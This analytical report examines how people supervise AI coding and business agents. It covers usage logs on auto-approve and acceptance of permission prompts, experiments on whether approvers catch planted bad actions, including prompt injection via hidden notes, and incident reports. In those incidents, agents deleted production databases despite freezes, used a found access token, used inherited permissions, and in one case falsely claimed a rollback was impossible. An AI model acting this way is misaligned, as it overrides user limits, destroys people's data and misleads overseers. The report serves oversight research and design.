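Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, in which no action waits for approval, in about 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. These records are much stronger evidence that heavy users of agents approve fewer steps, which Stack Overflow's survey only suggested.

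Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, so monitoring replaces prior approval.

Interruptions are a weak measure of monitoring. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt sets off about ten actions on average, so users who interrupt 9% of turns stop the agent less than once per hundred actions. Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

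The rise in auto-approve could also come from a changing mix of users. Suppose 1,000 people start using Claude Code, and 200 of them (20%) auto-approve everything from the first day. If 100 of those 200 reach 750 sessions, but only 150 of the other 800 do, auto-approvers will make up 40% of the people who get that far, even though nobody has changed a setting. The heaviest users in Anthropic's data were unusual. The auto-approve figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

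Changes in the mix of users may already have affected Anthropic's figure for the longest turns. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that they shortened partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

Following the same people over time would help to separate these explanations. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this for 400 people who reviewed AI agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the later half. Most reviews that did not approve the changes were comments rather than refusals. The reviewers also left fewer comments on the code as they gained experience,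 while approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell.

Individuals seem to become more willing to approve agents' work, so a changing mix of users is less likely to explain all of Anthropic's trend. But a rise of six points is much smaller than Anthropic's rise of more than twenty, and approving a change is different from switching approval off. Yu and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved. If it had, more approval would have been reasonable.

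Another possible cause is that Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so even users who wanted auto-approve from the start had to find the setting and change it. This could easily explain a rise over the first few dozen sessions. It is a weaker explanation for a rise that continues over hundreds of sessions, because changing the setting takes only a moment.

These figures cover only interactive sessions. The Anthropic follow-up also excludes non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. In non-interactive use, a script typically starts the agent and nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, so unapproved actions are probably more common across all of Claude Code than in interactive sessions.

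### What the tool calls show

For the API, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls:

| What Claude judged | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A human was in the loop in some way | 73% |
| The action was irreversible | 0.8% |

The 73% is not an approval rate, because "in some way" could include a person who gives the agent instructions as it works but never approves a particular action. Claude also sometimes found human involvement where there was none, because a conversation can include the words of someone who isn't in charge of the agent. On the marketplace, for example, a buyer's complaint about a cracked kettle might make the refund look supervised.

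By contrast, when Claude classified a call as having no human involved, it was nearly always right. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, and the remaining 27%, the calls classified as having no human involved, is the more reliable figure. One of its footnotes gives 80% as the upper bound on direct human oversight, but that is the share of calls with any safeguard.

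Even the 27% isn't a reliable measure of unapproved action, because a customer's own software may hold some of those calls for approval. The share of calls with prior approval is probably well below 73%, but the exact share can't be determined from the data.

Counting tool calls also gives more weight to agents that take many steps, as in the earlier example of 100 companies. If those agents are more likely to run without human involvement, the 73% figure understates the share of deployments that involve a person.

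Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Supervision may still match the stakes, because complex tasks aren't necessarily riskier. Changing a seller's bank details is simple but can do a lot of harm if it goes wrong, while a compiler may take thousands of steps to write and harm nobody if it doesn't work.

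The most useful figure for a graduated trust model would be the share of irreversible actions that a person approved. Anthropic doesn't report that share, and its other figures aren't enough to calculate it. Irreversible calls make up only 0.8% of the total, so they could all be among the 73% of calls with some human involvement or all among the 27% without any.

The closest evidence is Claude's scoring of actions for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Few groups of similar actions scored high on both. For example, retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. That risk score seems low for trades that could permanently lose someone's money, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

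Only a small share of the calls were irreversible, but that still amounts to about 8,000 in the sample alone. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake. If none of those calls were irreversible, the rate among the remaining calls would be about 1.6%.

The marketplace's agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day, so even if only 0.8% were irreversible, it would take 16 irreversible actions a day, or more than 5,800 a year. Its actual share would be much higher, because Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. If the agent answers each of its 400 daily messages, emails alone make up 20% of its calls.

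### How often users accept a prompt

When Claude Code asks for approval, users nearly always give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accept 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), reports 97%. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the share of prompts that users refuse fell by more than half.

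A high acceptance rate, like a low override rate, doesn't prove that people are approving actions without reviewing them. Anthropic agrees that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a 97% acceptance rate suggests many people are clicking by reflex. It points out that when Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work, by contrast, users reject it 39% of the time.

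The contrast is only suggestive, because people can reject a safe plan when they prefer a different approach, and they have less reason to object to a command that runs the tests. Users also seem to care more about plans in general. In the Anthropic follow-up study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Researchers have to show people a dangerous command in an experiment to find out whether they would notice it.

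The 97% figure also excludes every action that didn't trigger a prompt, and many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) run without asking. Some of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

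A developer who accepts 97% of prompts may therefore have approved only a small part of what her agent did. The acceptance rate also seems to have risen, although exempting routine commands should lower it by leaving prompts that are riskier on average. Users may be paying less attention, or the agent may be proposing fewer bad commands.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found declared permission limits in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files from public code projects. The paper presents this as only a rough indication because its method of reading the files was fragile. Users may also keep personal permission rules in private settings, so the public files can't show how many people have set any.

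### The change of default in August 2026

Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", which replaces the user's approval with an automated check, the default for new sessions on its main individual and team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it, and enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, although Anthropic planned to change their default too. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

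In Anthropic's own tests, an earlier version of the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A later version missed 11% of dangerous commands.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reported the change the day after the announcement. In it, the software developer Simon Willison also quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

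An action checked only by software has not been approved by a human, however good the check is. By default, Claude Code now takes most actions without a new user's approval. If Anthropic repeated its February study and counted auto mode as auto-approve, the share of new users' sessions with auto-approve would rise from about 20% to nearly all, even if people trusted agents no more than before. Comparisons of usage before and after August 2026 need to allow for this.

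Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is a graduated trust rule, but it relies on users to apply it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts, since an agent that doesn't stop does more work.

### Records from other coding agents

OpenAI's figures suggest that most of a coding agent's actions can go ahead without approval even in manual mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in an illustrative snapshot of use within the company. Of these, 9,280 (about 93%) stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where the agent may work without asking. The other 720 would have needed a person's approval in manual mode.

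The snapshot comes from a mode in which a separate AI agent, rather than a person, reviewed the 720 requests. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven, which left three for people to answer.

The coding tool Cursor also uses automated review, which is now the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. This figure is not comparable to OpenAI's 7%, which is a share of actions that would need approval in manual mode. A chat can contain many actions, so Cursor's users are probably interrupted over a much smaller share of actions.

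The number of prompts depends heavily on which actions require approval. Claude Code's old default, for instance, required approval for every shell command. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of almost 18,000 coding sessions, found that shell commands made up more than 45% of tool calls. The sessions, mostly with Claude Code, came from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Under the old default, those developers would have seen far more prompts than Codex users doing the same work, unless they had exempted some commands.

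Users in SWE-chat interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, about the same rate as Anthropic's new users. In another 45.7% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. These developers seem to supervise the agent more by reviewing what it has just done than by stopping it midway. Reviewing afterward works well for unreleased code, but it would be too late for a payment.

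The two sets of records differ on how often agents consult their users. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely asked. Different users and definitions may explain the difference. Either way, these questions can't replace an approval rule, because only 11% of Claude's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The most common reason (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches.

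Even a recorded approval may not come from a person. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of Bashi AI, a financial-technology startup in London where he is technical lead. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change to the main version of its code. All 263 changes merged between 3 and 16 October, apart from those by automated update software, had a valid approval on record. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account.

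Manji had made some of those decisions himself and left others to agents, but he kept no record of which were which. GitHub listed them all as ordinary approvals by him. This was one team with three engineers, so it's unclear how common the problem is, but it could affect any study that counts approvals by account, including the one by Yu and colleagues. Manji recommends keeping separate records of who had the authority to make a decision and whose account submitted it.

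## Experiments on whether human approvers catch mistakes

Usage logs show that people accept almost every approval prompt, but not whether they would notice a dangerous one. Experiments can measure this because researchers plant the mistakes and so know which requests a careful person would refuse. In recent studies of people supervising AI agents, the share of planted problems that participants noticed ranged from under a tenth to about three-quarters. Much of that variation comes from differences in what participants could see and whether they knew they were supposed to check.

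### Approving an agent's actions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the approval step in a graduated trust model. Eighty unpaid volunteers each approved or denied twelve proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows both the tool and the recipient, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

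Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Bad actions caught | Good actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

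In the invoice example, the reviewer learns from the consequence statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and is about to go to the auditor, but still has to judge whether that breaks the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The consequence statement's advantage over the log is less certain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis.

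In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. About a third of them approved the lounge pass, and 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

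Approving these actions wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some participants may have liked the idea of a lounge pass, especially with no real money at stake. The 59.6% therefore reflects both how much attention participants paid and what they liked, and people might be stricter with their own money.

### Checking an agent's work

Programmers do worse at catching an agent's mistake when the code seems to work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers caught and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

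*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants dealt with whatever mistakes the agent happened to make. One task was to work out whether a family would save money by buying annual aquarium passes. The agent often couldn't find the price for a child and guessed it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong.

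The lowest detection rates come from a study of deception, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). It gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had compromised. For example, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of candidates. With a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed anything odd. The share was 20% with a reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and 25% when an alert interrupted participants after a suspicious reply.

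Li and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing, so these figures aren't approval rates. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes, so the comparison between warnings needs some caution. But the study is probably closer than the approval experiments to how people use agents at home, since its participants were trying to finish a task. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers knew their job was to approve or deny, and half of what they saw was bad. A supervisor with other work to do would probably catch a smaller share than the 45% to 76% caught in that experiment.

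### Older research on people and automation

Psychologists studied people who supervise autopilots and alarms long before anyone supervised AI agents. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of that research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, distinguishes complacency, in which people monitor a machine too little, from automation bias, in which people let its output replace their own checking. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the machine doesn't flag and to follow its incorrect advice. Both affect experts as well as beginners. The review concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

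The newer studies mostly agree, except on whether expertise helps. In Li and colleagues' study, IT professionals noticed no more than other people did. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, however, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Skill probably helps people who are already looking for a mistake, but it may not make people more likely to look for one.

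*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on human-AI teams more broadly. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in tasks where the AI was better than the person. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise this as the teams doing worse than either alone, which is too strong, because people generally did better with AI help than without it.

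Accuracy is the wrong measure for judging human approval because it counts refusing a good action and approving a bad one as equal mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed transfers are bad, and a reviewer performs as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the short description. She will stop four or five of the bad transfers and wrongly refuse about 83 good ones, raising the number of wrong decisions from 10 to about 88. The company may still save a lot of money if a wrong refusal only leads to a phone call and a bad transfer loses $20,000.

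Findings about attention and trust are likely to outlast the systems in these studies. Hossain and colleagues, Yan, and Dissanayake and colleagues all scripted the mistakes, so their catch rates don't depend much on how capable a particular model was. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, which has since been replaced, but their attacks also worked on other models. The aquarium result is more likely to become outdated, because a newer agent might find the child's price. The experiments in the Vaccaro meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly concern AI systems that advise people rather than agents that act. Better agents will presumably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

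### Why people approve bad actions

Reviewers can't catch a mistake if the approval prompt doesn't show what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them. In one, the agent asked to run a script called setup.py. Approving this routine-looking request lets the agent run anything the script contains.

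Information also has to be easy to check. In Li and colleagues' study, interrupting people raised the share who noticed a bad cover letter from 6% to 40%. The share who noticed that the agent had inflated one company's price in a travel booking rose only from 8% to 15%, because checking meant going through the itinerary in detail. A change of bank details on the marketplace is more like the travel booking, because the supervisor has to ring the seller to find out whether the request is genuine.

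These experiments hardly test the usual explanation for rubber-stamping, which is that people get too many requests. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts and Hossain and colleagues' saw 12, while a busy supervisor might see hundreds a day. The evidence for approval fatigue comes from older research on competing tasks and from logs in which reviewers approve more as they gain experience. Together they make a good case, but nobody has measured how quickly the catch rate (d in the approval rule) falls as the number of requests grows. The drop from 70% to 10% in the earlier example, where a supervisor has to review refunds as well as transfers, is therefore an assumption.

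None of these experiments gave people the same requests with different deadlines, so it is hard to separate the effect of time pressure from that of effort. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect, so the gap doesn't show how many more defects they would have caught with more time to look. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one person admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing.

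Mistakes are also far rarer in practice than in the laboratory, where researchers need many of them to measure anything. Dissanayake and colleagues have some evidence on how quickly attention fades. When a hidden defect came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, programmers caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But if one success can relax people even half that much, a supervisor will find it hard to catch one bad transfer in two hundred.

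Some people check an agent's work but still defer to it. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described supervising agents less as their confidence in them grew. Even warnings led some of Li and colleagues' participants to trust the agent more. They missed the attack and took the alerts as a sign of a careful system. Similarly, in a Volvo experiment reported by The Straits Times, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

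Supervising an agent may also narrow people's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested manipulative website designs, participants who supervised an agent focused more on its chosen path and less on the rest of the page. Even so, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks when supervising, often because they ended the task once the agent did something unexpected. That strategy is crude, but it may be a good one for large payments.

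Elish's "moral crumple zone" explains why companies can leave these problems unfixed. Elish argues that the human in an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. A reviewer who saw only the short description couldn't know that the auditor's file contained raw invoice rows. If the company disciplines her for approving it, managers can treat the matter as closed and keep the same prompt, and the next reviewer will probably miss the same thing. The experiments don't test whether fear of blame makes reviewers more careful or just makes them refuse more good requests.

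### Better prompts and second reviewers

Giving reviewers better information has the strongest support of any remedy, but it requires a person or system that can produce that information. Hossain and colleagues gave their volunteers correct statements of the consequences. In a separate test, their monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no useful statement about the rest. The software bases its statements on its own record of what the agent did, not on the agent's account.

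If software can detect that many violations, it may be better to let it block them. When the monitor blocked actions automatically, the share of test runs with a harmful result fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. None of the volunteers' prompts did as well, although the two tests used different cases. A restriction as clear as "summary totals only" may not need a person to enforce it. Reviewers are more useful when the software can't determine whether an action breaks a rule, or when nobody has written a rule that covers it.

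None of these studies tested a second reviewer, but their figures allow a rough comparison. One person who sees the short description misses 55% of bad actions. If two people reviewed it independently and either could refuse, together they would miss about 30% (0.55 × 0.55) and catch 70%. They would take 33 seconds between them and refuse 16% of good actions. One person with the consequence statement also takes 33 seconds, but catches 76% of bad actions and refuses 14% of good ones.

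Two people who look at the same poor prompt aren't really independent, as with a second signature on a payment. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer would help more if she called the seller while the first read the agent's log.

### Feedback and planted errors

Planted errors can measure a reviewer's catch rate and may also improve it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers how their first three solutions had performed before giving them three more tasks. The programmers fixed 27.8% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51.4% after it. If the tasks are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that gain runs from about 2 to 46 percentage points. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. The programmers were almost as confident after the feedback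 as before, including about the defects they missed.

Planting errors might also help by making bad requests less rare. If attention fades after a run of correct work, an occasional planted fraudulent request could restore it, much as the visible failures seemed to do for the next task. But the effect of those failures apparently faded after a single correct task, so a company might have to plant errors fairly often. Reviewing them would take time, and the software would have to keep approved fakes from reaching the payment system.

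### Fewer requests, plans and checkpoints

Cutting the number of requests saved time in Yan's experiment but didn't improve the catch rate. In one group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants in this group spent about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 seconds for those who reviewed every action, but their catch rate was slightly lower, at 53.9% against 59.6%. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to set in, so the result doesn't refute the case for asking less often. It does suggest that companies shouldn't expect reviewers to become more alert just because the easy requests are removed.

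A third group set their own standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending and deleting. They blocked only 39.6% of bad requests. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved 67% of the bad requests they saw. People who were asked to approve every action let through 40%. Some of the later recruits could only join the standing-rules group, so its members may have differed from the others. Still, the result is a reason for caution about earned autonomy and other schemes that reduce prompts, because setting rules may make people feel they have already dealt with the risk.

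Approving a plan takes less effort than approving every step, but a good plan doesn't guarantee good execution. The plans to compare aquarium prices and to send an auditor summary totals were both sound. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let users edit an agent's plan and then follow its execution. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research finding that involving users in planning doesn't lead them to trust an agent appropriately. The agent in *Plan-Then-Execute* ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a long-outdated model, so its plans were probably worse than those of current agents. Users reject plans much more often than single commands, which suggests that they read the plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, recommends confirming the goal and scope before work starts as well as approving risky actions, but doesn't test the combination.

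Checkpoints during the work are a compromise between approving the plan and approving every step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) timed these checks with a formula that weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. The 48 participants finished 13.5% faster with checkpoints than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checkpoints. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but were slightly slower when it came late. These results measure time and preference, not the share of errors caught. The formula assumes that the agent can redo its work, so it shouldn't be used to time checks on irreversible payments.

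The display at a checkpoint can also mislead people. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The third study built that list into a full interface. People found errors faster, but overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a negligible change in a study of twelve people. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the old display, so a row of green ticks may reassure people without making them better at checking.

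### Responsibility and deterrence

Supporters of human approval can accept that approvers catch few mistakes and still want a person to sign. A signature shows who made the decision, which helps a seller who has lost money get an answer and may push the company to choose a competent approver. Requiring approval may also deter misuse, because an employee who wants to send company money to a friend through the agent needs someone else to approve the payment.

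Even a mediocre catch rate can deter fraud, depending on who makes the attempt. If a reviewer catches 45% of bad requests and each attempt is independent, she has a 95% chance of refusing at least one of five fraudulent requests from an employee. One refusal may cost him his job, a penalty that cannot apply to the agent itself. An anonymous thief who emails the agent risks very little, and has a 98% chance of getting at least one of five requests approved. Approval will therefore deter insiders more than outsiders, unless the company blocks further requests after the first refusal.

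None of these experiments measures deterrence, so the argument for it relies mainly on experience with the two-person rule for payments. Deterrence also requires a reliable record of who asked for what. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

The argument about responsibility is weaker when the approver has no real chance of catching the mistake, because her signature mostly determines who gets blamed. A company can instead, for example, make a named manager responsible for the agent's spending limits and test results. That manager has more power to prevent losses than a supervisor with sixteen seconds per request. The Straits Times warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. If the marketplace believes its supervisor will catch every bad payment, it may not set a daily limit that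 would stop the agent without her.

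## Incidents reported with and without an approval step

Researchers who run experiments make sure that the reviewer sees the bad request, but in several well-known incidents the agent did the damage before anyone saw a request. An approval step can fail because the company has no rule for the action, software doesn't enforce the rule, the approver says yes without understanding the request, or the company has put the action in too low a stakes tier. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 illustrate these failures, though not all match them exactly.

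### An instruction in capital letters

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people make software by describing what they want. The agent deleted his live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles, according to SaaStr. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without his permission. He had also declared a freeze on all changes.

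That instruction was only text for the model to read. Replit used a single database for both testing and real data, the agent had direct access to it, and no software required Lemkin's approval before the agent's commands ran. SaaStr says that Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters, and that nobody could have enforced a freeze on Replit at the time. On 20 July, he complained publicly that freezes were unenforceable, and the agent broke another one seconds later.

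The deletion was therefore unapproved, although Lemkin had demanded approval. If he had answered a survey that week, he could truthfully have said that his agent needed permission to make changes.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted to "panicking", but this is weak evidence of why it ran the commands. The agent gave that explanation when Lemkin questioned it afterwards, and its account of the rollback was false.

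Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically, improve the restore function, and add a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. None of these is an approval step, but separating the databases limits what the agent can reach, which is much more dependable than warning it again. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Lemkin would also receive compensation.

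### One deletion in two tiers

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database in spring 2026. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, says the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching the agent would have had almost no chance to stop it.

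According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the agent had found an access token on a developer's machine. A token works like a password for software. This one was valid for the whole account, so the agent didn't need separate permission to delete the database.

When a person deleted something through Railway's website, they had to confirm the deletion and then had 48 hours to undo it, Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog. But a deletion request sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway had in effect put the same action in two stakes tiers, and agents mostly used the route with less protection. The weaker protection may have been reasonable when most such programs only ran commands a developer had written in advance.

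Railway recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware, and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. A confirmation prompt would have been less effective, because the agent could have answered it itself. In the approval rule, the delay raises r, the share of a loss that the company can recover, so less depends on a reviewer catching the request beforehand, although somebody still has to notice it within two days.

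### An agent with an engineer's permissions

In December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to track their cloud costs, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem.

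Accounts differ on what approval the agent needed. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that one of the Financial Times' sources said the engineers let the agent work "without intervention". *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, Cord Cutters News' retelling of the Financial Times story, adds that large changes normally needed approval from several people, and that the agent bypassed this requirement because it had inherited the engineer's permissions.

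Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests it wasn't mandatory for all such access before. The incident therefore probably belongs with cases where no approval rule applied. But if Cord Cutters News is right about the usual sign-off, a rule existed and the software didn't apply it to this engineer's account.

Amazon calls the incident user error because a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any tool or with a person typing the commands. The permissions were certainly a human mistake. But an engineer might have hesitated before deleting a whole environment, so the same excess permissions may be more dangerous when an agent has them.

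### Advice from an outdated wiki

Cases where someone approved an action without understanding it are harder to find in incident reports, perhaps because companies record the result as the approver's own error. The closest example comes from Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents within a week in early 2026. Amazon said in a second statement that, in one of the outages it reviewed, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

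The tool only gave advice, so the engineer wasn't strictly approving an agent's action. Like an approver, though, the engineer had to judge whether a proposal was right before it took effect. If an agent had asked to make the same change, the engineer might well have approved it.

Amazon doesn't say in its statement which outage this was, so it is unclear how much harm it did. The worst of that week's incidents stopped customers from checking out for about six hours, but it may have had another cause. Amazon maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let one team's error spread too far. Even by that account, better limits could have reduced the damage after the engineer accepted bad advice.

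### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

The best-known response to these outages is a reported Amazon rule that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Financial Times attributed the rule to a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. Amazon says the rule doesn't exist, but The Straits Times repeated the report without that denial.

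In its statement, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. That wording would not rule out an older requirement, but *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a broader denial by Amazon that these engineers need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

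The note may have described a plan that Amazon later dropped or narrowed. Without more evidence, it is safer to call the sign-off rule a reported proposal than a company policy. AWS's peer-review requirement is a better example of a company adding approval after an incident, because Amazon announced it itself.

The reported rule would also fit a graduated trust model poorly. It depends on the engineer's rank and whether they used AI, so a senior engineer would have to review a spelling fix as well as a change to the checkout page. "Controlled friction" for the most critical systems is closer to sorting changes by their stakes.

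### The same failures with money

None of these four incidents involved a payment, but the marketplace could suffer a financial version of each:

| Failure | Closest incident | How it could happen on the marketplace | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval rule applies | Kiro at AWS | The agent uses a supervisor's login, so the bank treats its transfers as hers | Give the agent its own login with narrower permissions |
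| Software doesn't enforce the rule | Replit | The agent's instructions require approval above $50, but the payment system will pay any amount | Put the limit in the payment system |
| Approval without understanding | Amazon's shopping site | A supervisor approves a new payout account after reading only the agent's summary | Have her ring the seller |
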